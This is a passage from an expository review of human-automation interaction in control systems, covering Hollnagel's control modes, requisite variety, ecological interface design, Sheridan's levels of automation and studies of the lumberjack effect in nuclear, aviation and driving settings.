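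With the wings level, she has a little more time. She looks for a cause, finds that the right engine is producing almost no power, and asks the other pilot for the engine failure checklist. Working through the checklist is tactical control. Once the aircraft is stable on one engine, she is back in strategic control, thinking about which airport to use, whether the remaining engine can hold this altitude, and what to tell the airline. Each step up is possible because the previous one gained her some time and understanding.

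An operator can, however, act in an orderly way and still be wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island acted on what they had learned when they cut the emergency cooling, and they were probably closer to tactical control than to panic. The four modes describe how people choose actions, and a well-organised crew that misunderstands the state of the plant can do more harm than a confused one that leaves the pumps alone.

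In a 1998 book on human reliability, Hollnagel used the modes to estimate how likely operators are to err. An analyst judges the probable mode from working conditions such as the time available, the training and the quality of the displays. This makes the model testable in principle. Researchers could give crews in a simulator the same engine failure with ten minutes' warning, one minute or none, and have observers classify each crew's mode without knowing how the flight ended. If crews with no warning chose their actions as methodically as the rest, that would be evidence against the model. Observers who knew the outcome could label any crew that crashed as scrambled, which would make the model fit any result.

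For bounded automation, this matters mostly for the timing of handovers. A controller that stops at its boundary and calls a person has met its specification, but if it calls her when the process is already moving fast, she may begin in scrambled control. Engineers could specify that the machine must hand over early enough for her to reach tactical control before she has to act. They would then need to find out how long that takes.

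### Requisite variety

Hollnagel and Woods also took the law of requisite variety from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who formulated it in the 1950s. Under this law, a controller needs as many different responses as the disturbances demand. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose that water enters a heated vessel at any of 12 temperatures and that the steam valve has 3 positions. Suppose also that, with the valve in any one position, each of the 12 inlet temperatures leaves the vessel at a different final temperature. A controller has to choose one of the 3 positions for each of the 12 cases, so it must use at least one position for 4 or more of them. Those 4 cases end at 4 different temperatures. However clever the controller is, the vessel will therefore show at least 4 final temperatures. In general,

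*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) / *V*(responses)

where *V* counts the distinct possibilities. To hold the vessel at a single temperature, the controller needs at least 12 valve positions.

Another remedy is to put a tank upstream that brings the water to one of only 3 temperatures before it enters the vessel, so that the 3 valve positions may be enough. Bounded automation works in the same way. A fence, a clamp or a narrow subject reduces the number of disturbances until a simple machine has enough responses for them. Cognitive systems engineers more often add responses instead, and in the 2005 book the operator's variety and the tool's variety supplement each other. Either approach can satisfy the law, but if an engineer can neither remove a disturbance nor build in a response to it, the operator will have to supply the response.

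The formula assumes that one response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. Shutting down a process often breaks that assumption, since a single action can make the plant safe after dozens of different faults. Engineers like a safe state so much partly for this reason, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

Besides having enough responses, a controller must be able to tell which one the situation needs. The crew at Three Mile Island could not choose the right response to the leak because they had not recognised it. Hollnagel and Woods similarly wrote that control requires a good model of the system being controlled.

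A designer can easily take variety away from the operator by accident. Bade quotes the 2005 book's passage on friendly screens that offer a few menu items or icons. Such a screen makes work easier in the situations the designer expected, but it forces people "to behave like automata" and leaves them no good way to try anything else. If a plant relies on its operator's flexibility to handle unplanned faults, limiting her to six buttons largely removes that safeguard.

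The same reasoning led Hollnagel and Woods to doubt that machines could adapt themselves to their users. People adapt to each other well because each is a good model of the other. Machines were poor models of people, and Hollnagel and Woods expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. They made an exception for well-understood, narrowly defined work, which is close to the advice that Bobrow and colleagues gave about expert systems. Experience could prove their forecast wrong. The law itself is mathematical, so no experiment can refute it, but an engineer can check whether a particular plant satisfies it. This check requires a complete list of disturbances, which nobody can produce outside a controlled environment.

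### Why spare capacity disappears

According to the law of stretched systems, which Hollnagel credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn, every system runs at its full capacity, and people soon use any improvement to work harder or faster. If a new tool saves air traffic controllers a third of their effort, the law predicts that they will soon handle more aircraft with about the same effort as before.

Hollnagel's slides use a calculation to show how little slack a busy system has. A controller takes 4.7 seconds to clear an arriving flight with the standard wording and 3.0 seconds with a clipped, informal version. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour require about 700, and saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes of every hour. The standard wording is there to prevent misunderstandings, so controllers who shorten it save time by giving up some protection. The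 slides also list the 2020 targets of the European programme for modernising air traffic management: three times the capacity, ten times the safety, half the cost and 10 percent less environmental impact. Hollnagel asks whether anyone could achieve all four at once.

This creates a problem for bounded automation that does not appear in the machine's specification. For example, a controller might be able to manage 8 aircraft by hand. Engineers install a tool that takes over the routine spacing, reasoning that she can go back to doing the work herself if it fails. Two years later, managers have noticed that she copes easily and have given her 14 aircraft. The tool is unchanged and still meets its specification, but when it stops, she has very little time for each aircraft, which is how an operator ends up in scrambled control. The fallback was adequate at installation but became inadequate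 as her workload grew, without anyone making a decision about safety.

The law needs to be more precise to be tested scientifically. It covers every system and every improvement, so a single lasting exception would refute it, but it sets no deadline, so a defender can always reply that the slack will be used up eventually. A testable version would name a measure and a period, for instance that within five years of getting a new tool, a control centre will be handling enough extra traffic to bring its controllers' workload back to the old level. Managers often buy automation because traffic is already rising, so a busier centre afterwards does not show that the tool was responsible. Comparing centres with and without the tool would help with this problem.

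### Laws that designers can break

The law of stretched systems belongs to a larger set of laws about cognitive work. Woods (2002) proposed four families of these laws in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. The paper also includes a contrast between people and computers, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It describes artificial agents as literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people as sensitive to context and having a stake in what happens. The 2006 book keeps the same general arrangement, with laws of adaptation, models, collaboration and responsibility.

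Sanderson explains that these laws are generalisations from decades of fieldwork in industries such as power generation, aviation and critical care. Designers can ignore them but will still face the consequences. She suggests that an analyst studying a new technology should look for places where someone has respected or violated a law. This is an efficient way to find problems but a weaker way to test whether a law is true, because an analyst who looks for examples will usually find some. Sanderson is aware of this and wants analysts to be ready for cases where the expected relationship is absent. Woods and Hollnagel wrote of putting their abstract concepts "into empirical jeopardy" in specific situations.

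One method they favour for this is the staged world, a simulation that keeps the essential features of a real job and presents a problem that researchers would seldom see in real work. Sanderson describes one by Smith, Woods and colleagues from 2013, in which experienced and less experienced paramedics handled two emergencies with computer-simulated patients. In the first, a man with chest pain appeared to be having a heart attack but had a clot in his lung, and the paramedic had to notice the signs and change the diagnosis. The second involved two shooting victims. The one with a head wound was unresponsive and slowly getting worse, while the one with a chest wound was responsive but in more immediate danger. The paramedic had to divide the care with a less qualified partner, played by a researcher.

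The researchers went through the recordings several times to find patterns of reasoning that separated the two groups. As Sanderson notes, they drew general conclusions about expertise but did not infer or invoke any laws. A study like this could test the contextual control model quite directly, since researchers can vary how much time people have and watch how they choose their actions. It would be little use for testing the law of stretched systems, which concerns what managers do with spare capacity in the years after a tool arrives.

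## Rasmussen's case for designing for events nobody foresaw

While Hollnagel and Woods studied the joint cognitive system as a whole, Rasmussen's group at Risø worked on the narrower problem of what an operator should be able to see when a fault occurs that nobody foresaw. Their answer relies on relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly. For example, water that enters a tank must either flow out or raise the level. A designer can write down such relationships without knowing what will go wrong, and if the control room displays them, an operator can notice when one stops holding.

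In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) classify events by whether operators are familiar with them and whether designers anticipated them. Operators handle familiar events from experience. For rare events that designers anticipated, operators have procedures and automatic controllers. When designers did not anticipate the event, operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen considered these unanticipated events the main cause of life-threatening accidents. Part of their evidence was Rasmussen's review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents in his 1969 paper on accident records. The errors in those cases arose when people met situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. Such a review probably exaggerates the share of unforeseen events, because faults that designers foresaw and dealt with seldom appear in accident records.

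Designers usually planned a panel by choosing a set of faults and working out what an operator would need to know to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that this method can't provide for a fault outside the set, even if the dials are clearly labelled.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

In 1983 Rasmussen divided skilled work into three kinds of behaviour. An operator running a heated vessel by hand would use all three. As she eases the steam valve open, she makes small corrections without thinking, which is skill-based behaviour. When the temperature passes 85°C, she closes the valve a quarter turn, because that has always worked or because it is the procedure in the manual. This is rule-based behaviour. If the temperature falls although the valve is open and the steam pressure is normal, she has no rule to follow. She has to work out where the heat could be going, guess that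 cold water is leaking in, and predict what would happen if she shut the inlet. Reasoning from an understanding of how the plant works is knowledge-based behaviour.

Rasmussen called information a signal when it guides movement directly, a sign when it sets off a rule, and a symbol when someone reasons with it. The same thermometer reading can be any of the three, depending on what the operator intends and expects, and people find it hard to switch between these ways of using it.

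Rules come from past events or from someone's guess about future ones, so when an event is new to both operators and designers, the operators can only reason about what to do. Rasmussen quoted the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. One operator, Frederick, explained that he had interpreted the high pressurizer level according to the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents the plant's designers had planned for. Another, Faust, recalled that the crew were still trying to determine "which procedure to go by", although nobody had written one for what was happening. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap. The crew followed a rule that had nearly always worked, without knowing the conditions in which it would fail.

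Reasoning is slow and can produce large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Those judging by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. More of those using arithmetic got the exact answer, but the spread of their answers was over ten times as wide.

People also avoid reasoning when they can. In Hollnagel's 1981 experiment, control engineers often treated the parts of a process as if they were arranged as they appeared on the display. Fischhoff and colleagues gave people diagrams of possible faults with some categories missing, and found that technical experts overlooked the omissions much as novices did. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that a display should let operators recognise by eye most of what they would otherwise have to work out, and still support them when they have to reason.

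### The abstraction hierarchy

Rasmussen devised the abstraction hierarchy to find the relationships worth displaying. It describes the same plant at several levels, from its purposes down to its hardware. One can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how it does its job. Someone repairing a television can decide at a high level that the power supply has failed, then examine only its components.

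Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, applied the hierarchy to DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated heating plant that Vicente designed for research. Two pumps drive two streams of water, and the valves can send either stream to either reservoir. Each reservoir has a heater. The operator adjusts six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting a changing demand for water from each.

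| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Enough water at 40°C and at 20°C |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores that physical laws govern | Water and energy entering, staying in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalized function | Standard jobs that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | Components and their settings | Valve openings, pumps on or off, heater settings |
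| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each valve, pump and reservoir is |

The links between levels show where an action will have side effects. Temperature depends on how much energy the reservoir holds for each litre of water, so an operator who adds cold water to raise the water level also cools the reservoir, which no redesign could change. The reservoirs also affect each other through the shared pipes, but the designers chose to accept this complication so that one stream can supply both reservoirs if the other stream fails.

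An operator who understands the link between level and temperature settles the level first and then adjusts the heater. In an earlier experiment with a similar simulated plant, most people had discovered this after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to learn this faster if the display made the link visible.

### Finding a leak without a leak alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that the warmer reservoir holds 600 litres at 40°C. Every minute 60 litres flow in at 10°C and 60 litres flow out, and the heater supplies just enough heat to keep the temperature steady. Then the wall cracks, and 5 litres a minute escape. The pumps, valves and heater all work normally, and the supply still meets demand. The temperature also stays at 40°C, because the heater is still warming 60 litres a minute. A low-level alarm set at half full would not sound for an hour.

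The mass balance for an intact reservoir is

d*V*/d*t* = inflow − outflow

where *V* is the volume of water and d*V*/d*t* is the rate at which it changes. With 60 litres coming in and 60 going out, the volume should not change at all. It is falling by 5 litres a minute, so the relationship no longer holds, and an operator who can see both sides of the equation can tell within minutes that something is wrong. Nobody had to think of a crack in advance.

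She still doesn't know the cause. A faulty meter that reads 60 litres of inflow when only 55 are arriving would produce the same mismatch as a crack. The energy balance separates these two cases. A crack leaves the temperature unchanged, but if less cold water is arriving and nobody has touched the heater, the temperature will begin to rise, here by about a quarter of a degree a minute. Neither balance can distinguish a crack from an outflow meter that reads 5 litres too low or a level gauge that is drifting downward, so someone has to check another instrument or look for a puddle.

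In the hierarchy, the effects of a fault spread upward. A hole in a reservoir disturbs the storage of water and heat, which upsets the mass and energy balances and eventually interferes with the plant's purposes. The operator can find the fault by following the links down from a threatened purpose to the part responsible.

A computer could also check the mass balance, and an engineer who favours bounded automation might well prefer that. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that control theorists were already comparing plants with models of normal behaviour and treating discrepancies as evidence of faults. They also describe an AI program by Davis that diagnosed electronic circuits this way, without a list of faults. An engineer can specify the mass balance completely even though nobody can list the faults that would upset it, so an alarm based on it would be a good use of bounded automation.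 Vicente and Rasmussen nevertheless leave detection, diagnosis and response to the operator. Their case seems strongest for response, because the best way to cope with a cracked reservoir depends on what else is working.

### From the analysis to a display

A conventional control room gives each sensor its own dial. To show what is wrong with this, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. She can't see the shoe, only 15 dials that give the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. The measurements are accurate, but she would have great trouble noticing that a lace had snapped.

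Rasmussen and Vicente's alternative is ecological interface design, named after ecological psychology, which studies perception as a relation between an animal and its surroundings. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, they had argued in 1989 that errors come from the way people learn and from rules that interfere with one another, and are not random events that better training could remove. They concluded that designers should make such interference less likely and help people recover from their mistakes.

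The method has a principle for each kind of behaviour:

- **For skills:** operators should act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a pointer to open a valve.
- **For rules:** each cue should correspond consistently to one constraint in the plant, so that a rule based on the cue still works in unusual conditions.
- **For knowledge:** the display should include every level of the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason from a picture and do not have to hold the whole plant in memory.

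For DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen drew the mass balance as a shape. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins the two. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. If the bottom is wider, the reservoir should be draining. If the reservoir cracked while the flows were equal, the operator would see a vertical line next to a falling level. A similar shape shows the energy balance, and a sloping line between the two shapes shows how volume and energy together determine temperature.

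Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* makes the hierarchy the starting point of a five-phase method. Work domain analysis describes the plant and its constraints. Control task analysis identifies what has to be done, such as filling an empty reservoir and bringing it to 40°C. Strategies analysis compares ways of doing it, such as heating the water after the reservoir is full or while it fills. Function allocation happens in the fourth phase, the analysis of social organisation and cooperation, when designers decide how people and machines will share the work. Worker competencies analysis then identifies the skills, rules and knowledge that each person needs.

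Older methods of task analysis typically set out one correct sequence of actions, which is little help once a fault has made a step impossible. Cognitive work analysis instead sets out the limits that any sequence must stay within. Sanderson distinguishes it from the cognitive task analysis that Woods and his colleagues practise, but stresses that the two methods share much of their history. Woods and Hollnagel had their own version of the abstraction hierarchy, called a goal-means network.

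### What happened when people used the displays

Vicente tested two displays of DURESS on theoretical experts and novices. One showed only the component settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The other added the flows and balances from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Participants watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its final state and diagnosed it. The plant ran normally in some trials, had a single fault in others, and behaved in ways that broke the laws of physics in a third group. Participants had no training in running the plant or finding faults, no feedback, and only one session to get used to each display, so nobody could rely on rules learned earlier.

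The fuller display led to better diagnosis, but mainly among the experts. Participants who remembered the flows and balances more accurately also diagnosed more accurately, whereas memory for the component settings wasn't significantly related to diagnosis. These results support displaying the higher levels to people who already understand the physics, but they don't show that ordinary operators would benefit. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised this when they proposed giving novices long practice with each display. Participants also only watched and never had to bring a faulty plant back under control.

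A later experiment by Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), was much closer to real work. Six licensed crews from a nuclear plant, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full simulator of that plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators. These operators also used a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels, and an improved version with some graphics and small trend charts added by process experts.

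Each crew used all three kinds of display. The plant's procedures could resolve the trouble in three of the scenarios but not in the other three. The researchers scored the period just before the first alarm separately from everything after it. They expected the ecological displays to do better overall, and most clearly in the scenarios without a usable procedure, where operators would have to solve problems for themselves.

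This turned out to be only partly right. The ecological displays markedly helped operators monitor for unanticipated events before any alarm sounded. They made no difference on any other type of task, including dealing with an unanticipated event after the alarm. Apparently, then, they did not help operators resolve trouble, although under the theory they should have supported problem solving too. One possible reason is that the alarm displays were identical in all conditions, so after the first alarm all operators had much of the same information.

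In a separate report, the team studied how well the operators understood the state of the plant. The ecological displays did better than the traditional ones only when the procedures did not apply. The researchers recommended supplementing the ecological displays with displays designed for particular tasks.

Six crews is a small sample, and if each crew ran each scenario once, there were only six runs for each combination of display and scenario type. The scoring was also open to bias. Process experts wrote down the best solutions beforehand, so an operator who improvised a good solution they had not thought of could have lost points. One expert awarded the points while watching the crew and could presumably see which display was in use. The experiment also tested only events that someone had foreseen well enough to program into the simulator, although the operators did not expect them and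 their procedures did not cover them.

Lau and colleagues mention one other test in a full simulator with licensed operators, which Jamieson ran for a petrochemical plant. The test confirmed many of the laboratory findings, so the benefit does not seem to be limited to simplified plants or student volunteers.

### Cost, sensors and trust in the designer

The analysis takes a lot of work. DURESS has ten controls and a handful of equations, whereas a nuclear plant has hundreds of components. Two universities and the Halden Reactor Project collaborated on the displays that Lau and colleagues tested, which still covered only one side of the plant. But because the analysis describes the plant itself, nobody has to repeat it for each new fault. It also starts from what people can perceive and work out, so Vicente and Rasmussen argue that its findings should outlast any particular screen technology.

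Complete applications in industry have been scarce. Lau and Jamieson, in *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor*, described evidence of benefits in industrial settings as "in short supply". McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed the applications published since 1992 and found them in many fields, but designers varied in how they used the framework. A good result for one "ecological" display may therefore be weak evidence for another. Vicente and Rasmussen could point to Beltracchi's nuclear overview display, which was based on similar ideas. It had been installed in an actual plant and the operators liked it, which is encouraging, although operators can like a display that does not improve their work.

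Dependence on sensors is a harder problem. If each flow meter on the cracked reservoir could be wrong by 2 percent, the two errors together could reach 2.4 litres a minute. An operator could still detect a leak of 5 litres a minute, but could not distinguish a leak of 2 litres from meter error. Some important quantities have no sensor. Three Mile Island, for example, had none for the amount of water in the reactor vessel. Vicente and Rasmussen replied that engineers can sometimes calculate a missing quantity from others, but the calculation relies on a model of the plant, and a fault may make that model wrong. They called for experiments on how much uncertainty operators could tolerate in such a display.

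Operators also have to trust that the designer has included the right relationships. People tend to forget whatever a diagram leaves out. In a study of management decisions, Smith found that people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people given none. An ecological display that omitted an important constraint could therefore mislead operators more than a plain panel would, because it would look complete.

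Vicente and Rasmussen accept that a fault can make some property important that nobody thought to display, such as the tension in a lace that has just snapped. But they expect this to matter less than it might seem, because mass and energy are still conserved in a damaged plant, and the available remedies depend on equipment the designer knows about. This argument is convincing for tanks, pumps and boilers, but less so for a hospital ward or a trading floor, where much of what matters follows no conservation law. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen considered it an open question whether the method would work outside process control.

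## The case for grading automation by level and by stage

A designer could let a computer raise the alarm about a leaking reservoir but leave the response to the operator. The compromise between bounded automation and cognitive systems engineering consists of choices like this one. Designers still divide functions between people and machines, as the Fitts list encouraged them to, but for each function they decide how much of it to automate.

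### Ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a report on controlling undersea robots remotely. People commonly assumed then that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter that idea. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the ten levels in what became their usual wording. The table's example, an overheating pump in a chemical plant, is invented.

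| Level | What the computer does | With the overheating pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator notices and decides what to do |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | Lists everything the operator could do |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Lists the three best actions |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends starting the standby pump |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Starts it when the operator presses "yes" |
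| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Starts it in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Starts it at once and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Starts it and records this in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | Starts it and displays a message only if a program rates the event as important |
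| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Starts it and accepts no instructions |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the operator is busy with another alarm. If she doesn't respond, the standby pump stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6. From level 7 upward, the computer has much the same control over the pump, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out. The list therefore combines who decides with what the operator knows, and a designer might want to set the two separately.

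### Four stages and a collision warning

The ten levels mostly describe how a person and a machine settle on an action, which is only part of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a different level for each stage. A hospital might let software diagnose an illness and leave the treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor make the diagnosis and a pump deliver the drug.

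For example, a car with a collision-warning system might be travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead. At the first stage, a radar measures the distance and the closing speed. At the second, a computer calculates that the car will hit the lorry in three seconds, and that stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 3.3 metres per second squared. The third stage is the choice between braking and steering round the lorry, and the fourth is carrying out that choice.

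One design fully automates the first two stages, sounds a buzzer and leaves the rest to the driver. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 metres before she brakes, and she then has to brake twice as hard as she would have at the start. Another design brakes automatically and notifies her afterwards, which is level 7 at the last two stages. Level 6 would be a strange choice here because giving her one second to veto the braking would use up 20 of the 60 metres.

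To choose between such designs, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider how each affects the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, skills and complacency (trusting the machine so much that she stops checking it). Neither design adds much workload if it rarely acts. Automatic braking is more likely to make a driver complacent, because she may look away from the road if she expects the car to stop itself.

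The secondary criteria include the machine's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system works with other systems. These can count against automatic braking. If the radar mistakes a metal sign for a lorry, a false warning will startle the driver, but false braking on a motorway could cause the car behind to hit hers. A sensible design might sound the buzzer at 60 metres and brake automatically at 30 if she has done nothing.

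Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, which seems too strong. The criteria make a good checklist, but a designer still has to weigh a little more complacency against a few more rear-end crashes, and the four stages don't provide a way to compare the two. Parasuraman and colleagues did suggest that quantitative models could help. They also accepted that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, which Hollnagel and Woods had been saying since the early 1980s.

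### Better routine work, worse recovery

Researchers combine levels and stages into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine works at a higher level or takes over a later stage. This measure ranks two designs clearly unless one automates more of the analysis and the other more of the action.

The main prediction is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. One of their examples is a navigation aid for surgeons. The more the aid does, the faster and more accurate a surgeon should be while it works, and the more trouble she should have if it suddenly fails.

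They had tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, with Linda Onnasch as lead author. Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did, treating two conditions as tied if their difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

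For example, an experiment might compare three degrees of automation and find that people did significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which did not differ. People did better with more automation in two of the three pairs, and the third is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
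| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the state of the process and where it is heading. The first two results support the trade-off, although recovery got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that studied it. The result for situation awareness was barely significant, and the one for workload fell short of significance. In two experiments, workload was higher with more automation.

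The meta-analysis also cast doubt on an earlier suggestion that a medium level of automation gives the best balance of routine performance and recovery. Recovery seemed to get worse with each increase in automation. The largest drop seemed to come when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action, plausibly because people who have to choose each action keep a better grasp of the process. In six experiments that compared designs on either side of this line, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six appear to have measured recovery, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both.

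The line between supporting a decision and automating it can also be hard to find in practice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it. The collision system has the same problem, because a driver who hears the buzzer will probably brake without considering whether to steer.

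Rank orders also leave out something a designer needs. Let *b* be the extra benefit of a higher degree of automation each time it works, *c* the extra loss each time it fails, and *p* the proportion of runs in which it fails. The higher degree is worth having if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc*, or

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If a more automated design saves a plant £1,000 on each ordinary run and adds £500,000 to the cost of each failure, it pays only if the automation fails less than once in 501 runs. The meta-analysis suggests that more automation usually brings both a saving on ordinary runs and an added cost when it fails. It can't show how large either one is, so the plant can't use it alone to decide which design to buy.

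### Expert operators in a realistic control room

In a 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They were replying to David Kaber, who had done several of the experiments himself. Kaber had admitted that the results often conflicted, and he wanted researchers to develop finer-grained levels. Jamieson, who had worked on the ecological displays for nuclear crews, and his co-author Skraaning doubted that more detail would help.

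They singled out the four studies without students. More automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse routine performance among military staff directing simulated drones, and no difference in the other two studies, so the benefit was not consistent. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a failure, and it found no effect. There was therefore almost no evidence on whether more automation helps or hurts skilled people's recovery from failures, the side of the trade-off that worries safety engineers most.

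Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to supply some. They had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each crew worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews then had to deal with a valve that failed to close, as had happened at Three Mile Island.

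The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well they handled the valve, and their measured situation awareness improved with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues raised several objections, the best of which is that the valve stuck but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the assistant itself stops working or gives bad advice. A more capable assistant that still works might well help a crew handle a stuck valve.

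They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, in which operators rated the importance of plant readings after the scenario had ended. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is strong too, because the Three Mile Island crew would probably have rated the relief valve as important.

Other objections were that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 reply had previewed nuclear results in which routine performance did not change. If these came from the same experiment, the reply is hard to reconcile with the first objection. The operators reported more trouble with being "out of the loop" as automation increased. Their reports are weak evidence about performance,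 but they come from people who know the job. Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more weight than they got.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a null result is still informative and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. They may be right, but an experiment in which the assistant never fails can't establish that. A better test would use the same kind of crews and simulator, have the procedure system work perfectly for a long time and then skip one step, and score both the routine work and the recovery.

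*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), also by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation events to argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. In some accidents, a faulty sensor fed bad data to an automatic system, which then worked as designed. The pilot still has to recover in such cases, even though no part of the automation has broken. The article drew fifteen commentaries. The nuclear study seems to have tested a real and common kind of problem that the lumberjack model had never clearly covered.

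Research on cars has not settled the matter either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. For example, some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, while others did not. The meta-analysis covered workload, gaze and side tasks, which are relevant to the trade-off but don't show how well drivers recover when the system fails.

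### Whether levels describe joint work

Even if the predictions held, a single scale might be a poor description of how people and machines work together. Pilots can steer by hand while a computer controls engine thrust, or set the thrust themselves while the autopilot steers, and neither arrangement is clearly the higher level of automation. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, found that several airlines had trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels. After some experience with it, the airlines dropped the hierarchy and told pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation.

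The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar view in 2012. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, reports that the Board's task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. The Board pointed out that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and each can have its own division of labour, which may change from minute to minute. It mainly objected to using levels as a roadmap for development, with each level a harder milestone than the last. It thought people often misread Sheridan's list this way, which is a milder criticism than saying the list is wrong.

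Bradshaw and colleagues go further and list the idea that levels are useful for such roadmaps as one of their seven myths. Woods is one of the four authors, so this criticism of the compromise comes partly from within cognitive systems engineering. They object that the levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, and that it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs at a higher level. They also think the levels encourage designers to divide up duties when the harder problem is getting people and machines to support each other.

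They would replace the single scale with at least two dimensions, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is how much freedom it has from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than their controllers allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. The opposite mismatch is a machine with more freedom than its abilities justify. On the ten-level list, a closely controlled rover and a much simpler machine could have the same number.

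Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and treats the two as separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene, and playing the piano is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, since it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. He thinks SAE, the engineering body that sets standards for cars, repeats this mistake in its six levels of driving automation.

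The surgical robot is a good example but does not quite refute the scale. The surgeon chooses where to cut and the machine controls the fine movement of the blade, but within each function, giving more of the decision to one still leaves less to the other. Shneiderman's picture works because it combines many functions, and it is a useful warning against rating a whole machine with one number. It is less helpful for a single function, such as deciding when to brake.

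The critics also disagree about what should replace levels. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that can act as team players. Shneiderman rejects the comparison with teammates and wants powerful tools that people control.

### What a simple scale is good for

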